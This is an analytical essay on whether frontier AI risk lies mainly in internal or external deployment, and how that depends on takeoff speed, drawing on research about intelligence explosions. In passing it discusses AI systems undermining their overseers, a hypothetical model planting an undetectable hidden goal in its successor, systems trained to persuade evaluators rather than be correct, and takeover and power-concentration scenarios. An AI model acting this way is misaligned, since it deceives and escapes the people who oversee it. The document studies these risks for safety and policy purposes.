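# Takeoff speed and whether AI risk lies mainly in internal or external deployment

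## Internal deployment, external deployment and what it means for one to dominate risk

Companies that build advanced AI use their newest models internally before anyone else can. A model may write code, run experiments and prepare training data for its successor. Customers get it weeks or months later, and sometimes never. Researchers and officials who expect serious harm from AI disagree about whether the greatest danger arises inside the company, where few outsiders can see what the system does, or after release, once millions of people, firms and government agencies use AI and depend on it.

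A forecast of takeoff speed might settle whether AI risk lies mainly in internal or external deployment. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens, on a stated measure such as AI capability or economic output. If takeoff lasts only a few months, the most capable systems would do most of their work inside the company that made them, because hospitals and banks often take longer than that to buy and install new software. The decisive mistakes would then probably happen inside that company too. If takeoff lasts twenty years, each generation of AI has time to spread through the economy, along with its faults.

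This is plausible, but it depends on terms that people use in different ways. Someone who counts a test run as "deployment", or who classifies a risk as internal or external by where its victims live, will draw a different conclusion from the same forecast.

### Inside, outside and in between

Internal deployment means use of an AI system only within the company that developed it. One example is a coding assistant that only the developer's own engineers can use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define the term in much the same way in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also distinguish internal deployment from development, when people are still building a tool and do not yet rely on it.

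External deployment is the use of an AI system by people or organisations outside the developer, such as a shop owner who pays for a chatbot to answer customers' emails. The system may reach its users as a finished product, through an interface that lets programmers connect their own software, or as downloadable weights (the numbers a model has learned in training). A company can withdraw a product, but not weights that other people have already copied.

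Limited release is external deployment to selected partners only. For example, a bank's security team might get a model that the public cannot buy and use it to look for flaws in the bank's software. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, and that on 7 April the company announced the model and opened it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic planned no general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, which would also have been useful to attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists a later extension of the partner programme to about 150 more organisations, though access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, again went only to a small vetted set. A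 limited release can therefore range in size from a handful of testers to a fair-sized market.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "only" in the definition of internal deployment. A company may sell a model to the public and also run it on its own training computers, with permission to launch experiments. They point out that the definition seems to leave out this second use, although it may be the more dangerous one. They instead count a model as internally deployed if it does work that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, regardless of who else can use it. Their preferred term for models that nobody outside the developer can use is "unreleased models".

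Their worry is sound, but the older definition can meet it if applied to systems rather than models. A model is the trained program, and a system is that program together with its tools, instructions and permissions. The public chatbot and the research assistant on the training computers may have identical weights and still be two systems, one deployed externally and the other internally. The two can differ greatly. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have write access to experimental code or the power to start a training run. External users get filters, usage limits and logged access. Their use also leads to complaints, news stories and outside research that regulators can learn from, whereas regulators get no such signals from an internal system unless the company shares them.

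Borderline cases can be classified by who sets the system's tasks, and for whose purposes. Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model a hacking exercise as a safety test, and the model gets through a badly configured barrier into a stranger's server. Strictly speaking, a test is development, not deployment. According to Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), European law draws a similar distinction, since testing a system before it enters service does not by itself trigger the act. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because, as Kwon and Casper observe, a developer can go gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, with no specific moment of deployment. For the purpose of locating risk, the test counts as internal because only the developer was running the system, even though the victim was a stranger.

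Whether a partner programme counts as internal or external deployment depends on what the partner does with the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, 2025). Under this definition, a partner that uses the model in its own business is part of a limited release, while an outside tester who probes it on the developer's behalf counts as internal. Stix and colleagues take a broader view of internal access, listing early-access participants and government partners among the groups that might have privileged access to an internal system.

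Government bodies can be classified the same way. A tax office that runs the model on its own files is an external user under limited release. A public institute that looks for weaknesses in the developer's safeguards, as British and American government testers have done for Anthropic and OpenAI, is an evaluator. If a state took over the developer outright, its use of the system would become internal, and most of the worries about use hidden from outsiders would then apply to the state.

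### The harms at issue

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because the developers rewarded a poor stand-in for what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Misalignment can also arise because a system draws the wrong lesson from good training. In one game, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but how much damage a misaligned system does depends on what it is able and permitted to do.

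Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, temporarily or permanently. Definitions differ on how severe it must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios with no clear path back to control, whereas *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also includes a "bounded" category for events that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The difference between active and passive loss of control matters more for where the risk lies. Active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, could happen inside a single company. Passive loss of control requires widespread use, because it occurs, Bengio and colleagues explain, when society adopts AI so widely and relies on its decisions so heavily that human control erodes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) likewise describes how loss of control can build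 up through drift and dependency.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The familiar case is a criminal with a public chatbot, but the person could also be an employee with a helpful-only model. Delaney and colleagues treat such insiders as one of the two main threats from internal models, along with misbehaviour by the AI itself. The Californian law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident.

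Concentration of power is the gathering of economic, political or military power in a few hands, without the usual checks. Stix and colleagues describe how a company might gain such power by replacing a few hundred AI researchers with AI systems equivalent to tens of millions, and giving only its leadership access to them. They also raise the possibility that an employee could tamper with training so that later models stay loyal to that employee. This harm can occur without any system malfunctioning, because even a perfectly obedient system can concentrate power if it obeys too few people.

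### Three readings of "dominates"

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Internal deployment dominates if it accounts for most of the total risk. Attributing risk this way is difficult because the events leading to a single catastrophe can happen in several places.

The simplest way to classify a risk as internal or external is by where the harm occurs. Investigators can usually establish this afterwards, but it is nearly useless as a guide to the dispute about takeoff speed. A frontier developer employs only a few thousand of the world's billions of people, so a pandemic or power grid failure will mostly harm people outside the company, however it began. Classifying the risk by where the system was when it did the damage has a similar problem, because a fault that began in training will often appear only in a product.

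On a second reading, risk lies mainly wherever the point of no return occurs, after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe. The idea comes from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that planners should care about the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day may fall years before an AI holds any visible power. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a laboratory still has a superhuman AI contained, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. In another, many weaker systems across the economy earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. The concept works best when events are abrupt. Kokotajlo grants that people might lose this influence gradually over several years, in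 which case there is no single day to identify, only a period in which they lost most of it. This problem is most likely to arise in a slow takeoff.

On the third reading, which is practical, a risk belongs to the place where an intervention prevents the most harm. Kwon and Casper give the main reason to focus on internal deployment, which is that it lies upstream of external deployment. What a developer does with its systems internally shapes the products it can later sell, so fixing one fault early may avoid thousands of repairs after release. But someone has to find the fault first, and a dozen internal testers can miss what a million users come across in a week. In such cases, monitoring and quick recall after release may prevent more harm than another month of checks before it.

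An invented case shows how much the readings can differ. A company has a model, A, with an unnoticed flaw. When A grades financial accounts, it gives high marks to those that look tidy, whether or not the figures are right. The company has A write and grade most of the training material for its successor, B, and B learns to make accounts look tidy. Twenty large banks get B first. They move their bookkeeping and payments onto it and dismiss the staff who did this work. By the time an auditor finds odd results, the banks cannot run without B, their trading partners need B to settle with them, and the regulator decides against a recall. The company puts B on general sale. Four years later, during a market panic, thousands of firms discover that money on their books does not exist.

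The harm occurred in external deployment, among the firms that bought B. The point of no return came earlier, during the limited release, when the banks' dependence ruled out a recall. The best place to intervene was inside the company, where an expert checking a sample of A's grades might have caught the flaw within days. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with this sort of failure when they ask developers to disclose what proportion of changes to their training process a human expert reviews, since errors in that process can pass into successor models.

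Small changes to the story move the point of no return. If A had planted a hidden goal in B that no existing test could detect, the outcome might have been irreversible before the first bank signed. A recall would have stayed possible well into general sale if the banks had kept their staff and a working alternative. The harm occurs in the same place in every version. Speed matters for the other two readings because it affects how long people have to notice a fault and how much others depend on the system by then.

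Two hypotheses follow from this, and each could be false. The first is that internal deployment dominates risk if takeoff is fast. On this view, if AI goes from human-level ability to far beyond it within months, events inside the leading company will determine the outcome, and safeguards there will prevent the most harm. The second is that external deployment dominates risk if takeoff is slow. On this view, if the same change takes many years, the outcome will depend mainly on how AI spreads through the economy, the state and daily life, and safeguards there will matter most.

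## What takeoff speed measures

The length of a takeoff depends on when an author says it starts and ends, and on what the author measures in between. Authors have made very different choices, so a four-year takeoff is moderate by one well-known definition and might be slow by another.

### From an explosion to a growth rate

The mathematician I. J. Good described the process in 1965 but did not say how fast it would go. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that Good's idea implicitly involves repetition: the first AI builds a second, which builds a third. Good's description would fit rounds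 of ten years as well as rounds of a day.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how long takeoff would last in blog posts in late 2008, republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", nicknamed "foom", that would happen "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end, the AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

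Yudkowsky's reason was a feedback loop. An AI that discovers a better way to store memories can install it in itself and begin its next search with a better mind. This resembles using the interest from a bond to buy more bonds, which produces compound growth, whereas spending the interest leaves the yearly payment the same. Progress changes from a function of time alone, y = f(t), to a process whose rate depends on the progress so far, dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky thought that such a loop would either stall or accelerate out of control, because progress at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

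Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that sells almost nothing and uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. This is an extreme case of internal deployment. The closest real case Hanson knew of was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team, which in 1968 showed the public a computer mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had planned from the start to build tools that would help build better tools, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. This is good evidence against small teams with clever tools, but weaker evidence against a company whose AI systems could do the work of thousands of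 builders.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Bostrom also proposed that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to make the system smarter). If effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, progress slows by a third. An AI that works on its own improvement adds to the effort, so progress speeds up unless the remaining problems get harder just as quickly.

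Bostrom's ranges don't cover a takeoff of three weeks, but the bigger problem is deciding when a takeoff starts and ends. The research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoided this problem by measuring the world economy instead. Under the test in his *Takeoff speeds* (2018), takeoff is slow if world output doubles over "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. The word "complete" is necessary because any year in which output doubles falls inside some four-year period in which output at least doubles, so the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins.

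Even a "slow" takeoff is very fast, because an economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He thought someone would build a slightly worse AI first, and that it would already transform the economy.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates how little warning a slow takeoff might provide. Suppose AI can fully replace human labour, humans produce 100 units a year, and AI output triples annually. In successive years AI produces about 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300 units. Total output doubles in the last year, from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years it rose from 101 to 200, and a little growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet three years before the one-year doubling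 began, AI accounted for less than 4% of output. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only 12.5 units. Total output would have grown by just an eighth in the preceding four years, apart from any human growth, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Yudkowsky rejected this picture in a written discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, with no boom, until a superintelligent AI abruptly killed everyone. Christiano's test would classify this as fast only if "output" included an AI converting the solar system to its own purposes. Yudkowsky expected no boom partly because of regulation. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would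 barely affect the economy. If this is right, AI could become extremely dangerous before economic statistics change much. One advantage of Christiano's test is that economists already collect the figures it uses, whereas there is no agreed measure of superintelligence.

### Years of technology per year

Ajeya Cotra proposed another measure in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, *Not all short timelines are created equal*. The baseline is the average pace of progress over the last 20 years or so in physical technology, including batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace the fields will then make in each calendar year. An answer of fifty would mean that progress is fifty times as fast as before.

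On Cotra's fast curve, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, while physical technology changes little. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI creates technologies that would have taken humans centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology. On the slow curve, AI also improves AI, but this feedback loop requires machines to take over physical work too, including making chips. Progress is more gradual, and physical technology visibly speeds up before AI can do all of scientists' work. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect neither curve, because they think automated science would speed up research only modestly or just keep it from stagnating.

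Cotra chose physical technology partly because it better reflects how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. A graph of the AI's own abilities would climb rapidly but smoothly throughout the fast scenario, but outsiders would see little change in physical technology and then a great deal in a short time.

The disadvantage of this measure is that it combines how quickly AI becomes capable with how quickly laboratories, mines and factories can act on its ideas. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI cites Cotra as an example of the view that radical technology arrives within a few years of automated AI research. Epoch wants people to think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for capturing a star's energy. Someone could accept every step of Cotra's account of software progress and still expect the construction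 to take generations.

### Jumps, starting dates and the number of actors

*Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among widely used concepts that are bad for the debate because they are so unclear. Part of the confusion comes from using the words for properties of a takeoff other than its speed.

One of these is continuity. A continuous takeoff can still be fast, though the terms "soft" and "hard" can suggest otherwise. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes a soft takeoff as one without huge jumps and a hard takeoff as a sudden change of phase. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares takeoff to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep. It describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI improves without jumps, yet takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic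 value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Smooth causes can also have abrupt effects. One of Yudkowsky's examples in the 2008 debate was a nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron releases, on average, either 0.9994 or 1.0006 more. After 10,000 rounds, a thousand neutrons have become two or three in the first case and about 400,000 in the second. Conversely, a takeoff can include a jump and still be slow, for instance if one overnight breakthrough is followed by twenty years of small improvements.

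Timelines are forecasts of when takeoff starts, which is a separate question from how fast it goes. A person might expect human-level AI in two years and superintelligence thirty years later, or human-level AI in forty years and superintelligence the same month. Cotra thinks that people who expect slower takeoffs probably expect later starts too. The apparent speed also depends on which milestone marks the start. Cotra observes that people with the very shortest timelines tend to forecast a milder kind of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI). Because they count from an earlier milestone, they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they actually do.

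Hanson was concerned with breadth, or how many actors take part in a takeoff. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of a local explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. Hanson accepted that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying that the issue is how quickly one AI system would grow relative to the rest of the world. The table on that page lists Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion in which no single project gets far ahead, and Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting one actor to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on all others) without any sudden jump in AI development. Speed favours the leader because, as Ord notes, faster progress widens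 the gap to a rival a few months behind. But many actors could still share a fast takeoff if they all had access to the same advances.

### A takeoff that is both fast and slow

Suppose that in January 2031 a company's model becomes able to do all the work of the company's researchers, and the company uses it to develop a successor. By July the successor far outperforms the best human experts in every intellectual field. This would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale because it lasted months, but it matches the first stage of Cotra's fast curve. Most people in the current debate would call it fast when measured by AI capability.

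The rest of the world moves more slowly because chips are scarce, new medicines still need trials in patients, and power companies wait years for transformers. If world output is 100 at the start of 2031, it grows steadily to 120 at the start of 2034, 240 at the start of 2038 and 640 at the start of 2041, then reaches 1,300 a year later. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output doubles over the four years from 2034 to 2038 before it first doubles within one year, in 2041. It is also slow by Cotra's measure if engineers make three years' worth of progress in 2032 and ten years' worth in 2035.

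Both hypotheses about where the risk lies now apply to the same history. The successor's abilities grew so quickly that the company's staff had only six months to notice a fault in it, which suggests that the risk lies mainly in internal deployment. But the economy then took a decade to absorb the AI, which suggests that the risk lies mainly in external deployment.

A forecast of takeoff speed therefore has to specify a measure before it can support either hypothesis. The internal deployment hypothesis depends on how fast AI capability grows, and the external one depends on how fast AI is adopted. World output is a rough guide to adoption, but it can miss dependence on AI that adds little to measured growth.

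### Three explosions and who would control them

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, links the speed of takeoff more directly to where it happens. It distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves.

In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and other software, which produce better AI. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes an estimated three months or so, though smaller improvements after training take much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and produce a useful stock of chips. The chip production loop takes years, because robots have to build and run more chip factories and mine the raw materials.

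These delays matter because no loop can produce results faster than it completes its rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that AI capability can approach infinity at a fixed date, as it does in some simple models, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it and generate the data they need. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice in other companies, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Robotics has been slower still. The loops would probably add up in that order, giving three kinds of explosion:

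| Explosion | What AI automates | Who controls it | Countries most likely involved | How concentrated power is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very concentrated |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | More distributed |
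| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and chip production | The same owners, the chip supply chain and much of heavy industry | Those countries, China, the Gulf states and many others | Broadly distributed |

A software explosion could happen almost entirely within internal deployment. It needs no customers or new factories, so a single company with enough chips could get far ahead of everyone else. A full-stack explosion would be much harder to keep in-house because mines, building sites and power stations would have to use AI. Unless one company or state owned them all, this would mean external deployment on a huge scale. Suppliers that could refuse to cooperate would have some power over the process, which makes a takeover by one company's leadership less likely but does not protect against a fault in the AI that all these industries use.

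A takeoff that starts slowly can also become fast later. In the scenario Forethought calls gradual, the first two loops are too weak to accelerate AI progress. A full-stack explosion begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, and eventually becomes so fast that effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software) doubles in months or less. This is possible because the physical limits are so distant. Effective computing power could grow by an estimated factor of about 10^12 from software alone, and about 10^23 from all three loops using energy available on Earth.

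In the "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion stalls after roughly a thousandfold gain, and slower industrial growth takes over. The greatest danger could then move from the company to the wider economy. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip research and factory building so much that the later explosions start before the first has noticeably slowed.

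All three scenarios depend on how strong the loops are. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for the software loop alone, 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and 90% for all three loops. These estimates leave aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

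## Whether automated research can accelerate inside one company

The argument that a fast takeoff puts the main risk inside one company rests on the claim that once AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, a single developer could make years of progress in months with the chips it already has. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such an intelligence explosion is possible, but they describe the evidence so far as preliminary and mixed. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

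The loop begins when a company puts its best model to work on research. Copies of the model write code, run experiments and propose changes to how the company trains and runs its systems. Some changes reduce the compute needed to run a model, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make training more efficient, so the same chips can produce a more capable model. The company gets a larger or better research workforce without hiring anyone, and that workforce looks for the next improvement.

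Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and on a set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens to do what would take a person a day. The estimate divides the first figure by the second. It assumes that the AI is as good as an expert and no more expensive to run than today's models, and that the company devotes all of these chips to research.

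### A simple model of the loop

Most models of the loop adapt a 1995 theory of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In the simplest version, A is how much AI work the company's software can get from a fixed stock of chips, and E is the total research effort that has gone into that software so far. In suitable units, A = E^r. The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles each time E doubles. If r is 2, doubling E quadruples A.

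While people do the research, effort depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Doubling A requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the workforce is also twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

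If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.4 times as much work as the last, which is too much for a doubled workforce to do in the same time. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.8 times as much work, so progress speeds up. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
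|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. If r were 1, every doubling would take six months and all ten would take five years. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. If the switch to AI researchers shortened the first doubling to one month, even an r of 0.8 would give the thousandfold gain in about two years, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

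When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, about 55 months for an r of 1.2 and 29 months for 1.5. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the model must stop being accurate before then. It also leaves out experiments that need chips, tasks that only people can do, training runs that take months, and any limit on how good software can get. It does not distinguish between a million mediocre researchers and a smaller number of brilliant ones. Because it starts at full automation, it does not cover the period when people and AI share the work.

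### Diminishing returns

Research in most fields gets harder as it advances. Chan and colleagues note that steady progress in computer hardware, farming and drug development has required more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries come first. The model accounts for this through the parameter r, so its results depend heavily on the value of r.

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in published papers, a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, with its lower end just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) both include values well below 1, and the wider one runs from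 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill themselves distrust these numbers. Papers on language miss ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Their efficiency data are average growth rates, so they had to assume steady progress. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. The transformer, the design behind most language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If many discoveries are like this, r would be lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

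These estimates are also hard to apply to a single company, because they describe fields in which companies and universities borrow ideas from one another. A developer far ahead of everyone else would have little to borrow, and its AI workforce would have to replace the outside community that Hanson considered essential to innovation.

Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill to calculate how fast progress could become. They start from a doubling time of four and a half months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, and find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

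This calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. It also depends on a surprisingly large benefit from adding researchers. Their version of the model separates r into λ/β, where λ is the effect of having more researchers at the same time and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The average λ is 1.40, so doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, progress would still accelerate sharply, but each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up would then take about 23 months, which would give the company six more months to notice.

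*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between having more researchers and having better ones. It estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. The paper also compares other published estimates of the returns to software research, whose central values range from 0.8 to 4. Based on existing data, an explosion is therefore about as likely as not before the model includes other obstacles.

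### Chips for experiments

AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. If the AI workforce grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate r using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled each year. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, which is its estimated share of research spending, r is about 0.96. But in a software intelligence explosion only the workforce grows, and it has just the remaining third of the weight. Under a moderate assumption about how far researchers can substitute for computing power, every estimate of r then falls by a factor of three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to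 sustain the loop.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well researchers can replace chips. It uses 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 to study how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing power and staff as chips got cheaper relative to salaries. Its measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if extra thinking can make up for missing chips, and below 1 if research needs both.

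They found an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. When they repeated the analysis assuming that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments. The results differ because the price of a single calculation fell sharply over the decade, while leading models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment near their size rose faster than salaries.

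We cannot tell from the data which result is right. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that is hard to reconcile with this assumption. The estimate suggests that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

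Whether automated research can accelerate inside one company depends mainly on how much the company can learn from small experiments. More efficient software does not automatically help, because it also makes the largest training runs more efficient, and the experiments then have to be informative about those runs. But researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. If it does, a company might be able to replace one large test with a thousand small ones.

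Data could become scarce as well. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and code, models can generate their own practice problems and check the answers, and much of AI research is similar. Biology is different, which is one reason a company might still want data from outside users.

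### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 95% of research a thousand times faster, the other 5% determines the pace. At Anthropic, people already slow AI down in this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Eliminating the wait could make each session up to five times as productive, which gives companies a strong reason to hand the remaining decisions to AI.

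In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In their model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. A simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors reaches a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite values, within six years. This supports the view that automated research could accelerate, but not that a single company could do it alone, because part of the feedback comes from other sectors and from economic growth. Six years also leaves much more time for AI to spread than six months.

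Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of research much more than others, which could produce growth spurts that fade. Suppose two steps of training each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one step a hundred times as efficient, the total falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that step saves almost nothing. Some steps also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. AI will probably help most where it can check results with little computing power, as in speeding up code, and least with new model designs, which need large training runs to test.

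AI might also get rapidly better at AI research without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. The loop of AI improving AI requires only narrow capabilities, so it could produce a system that is superb at mathematics and software but mediocre at running a hospital. However, such a system might also discover learning methods that close this gap.

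### Steps that take time

The model in the table has no minimum length for a round of research. With an r of 1.5, its tenth doubling takes three weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. A company could work around this by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by using efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the next model bigger. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

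*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why adding researchers does not always speed up research. If a factory that makes robots hired every engineer in the world, it still would not double its productivity in ten minutes. The engineers would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. AI experiments also include calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they do not make any single experiment finish sooner.

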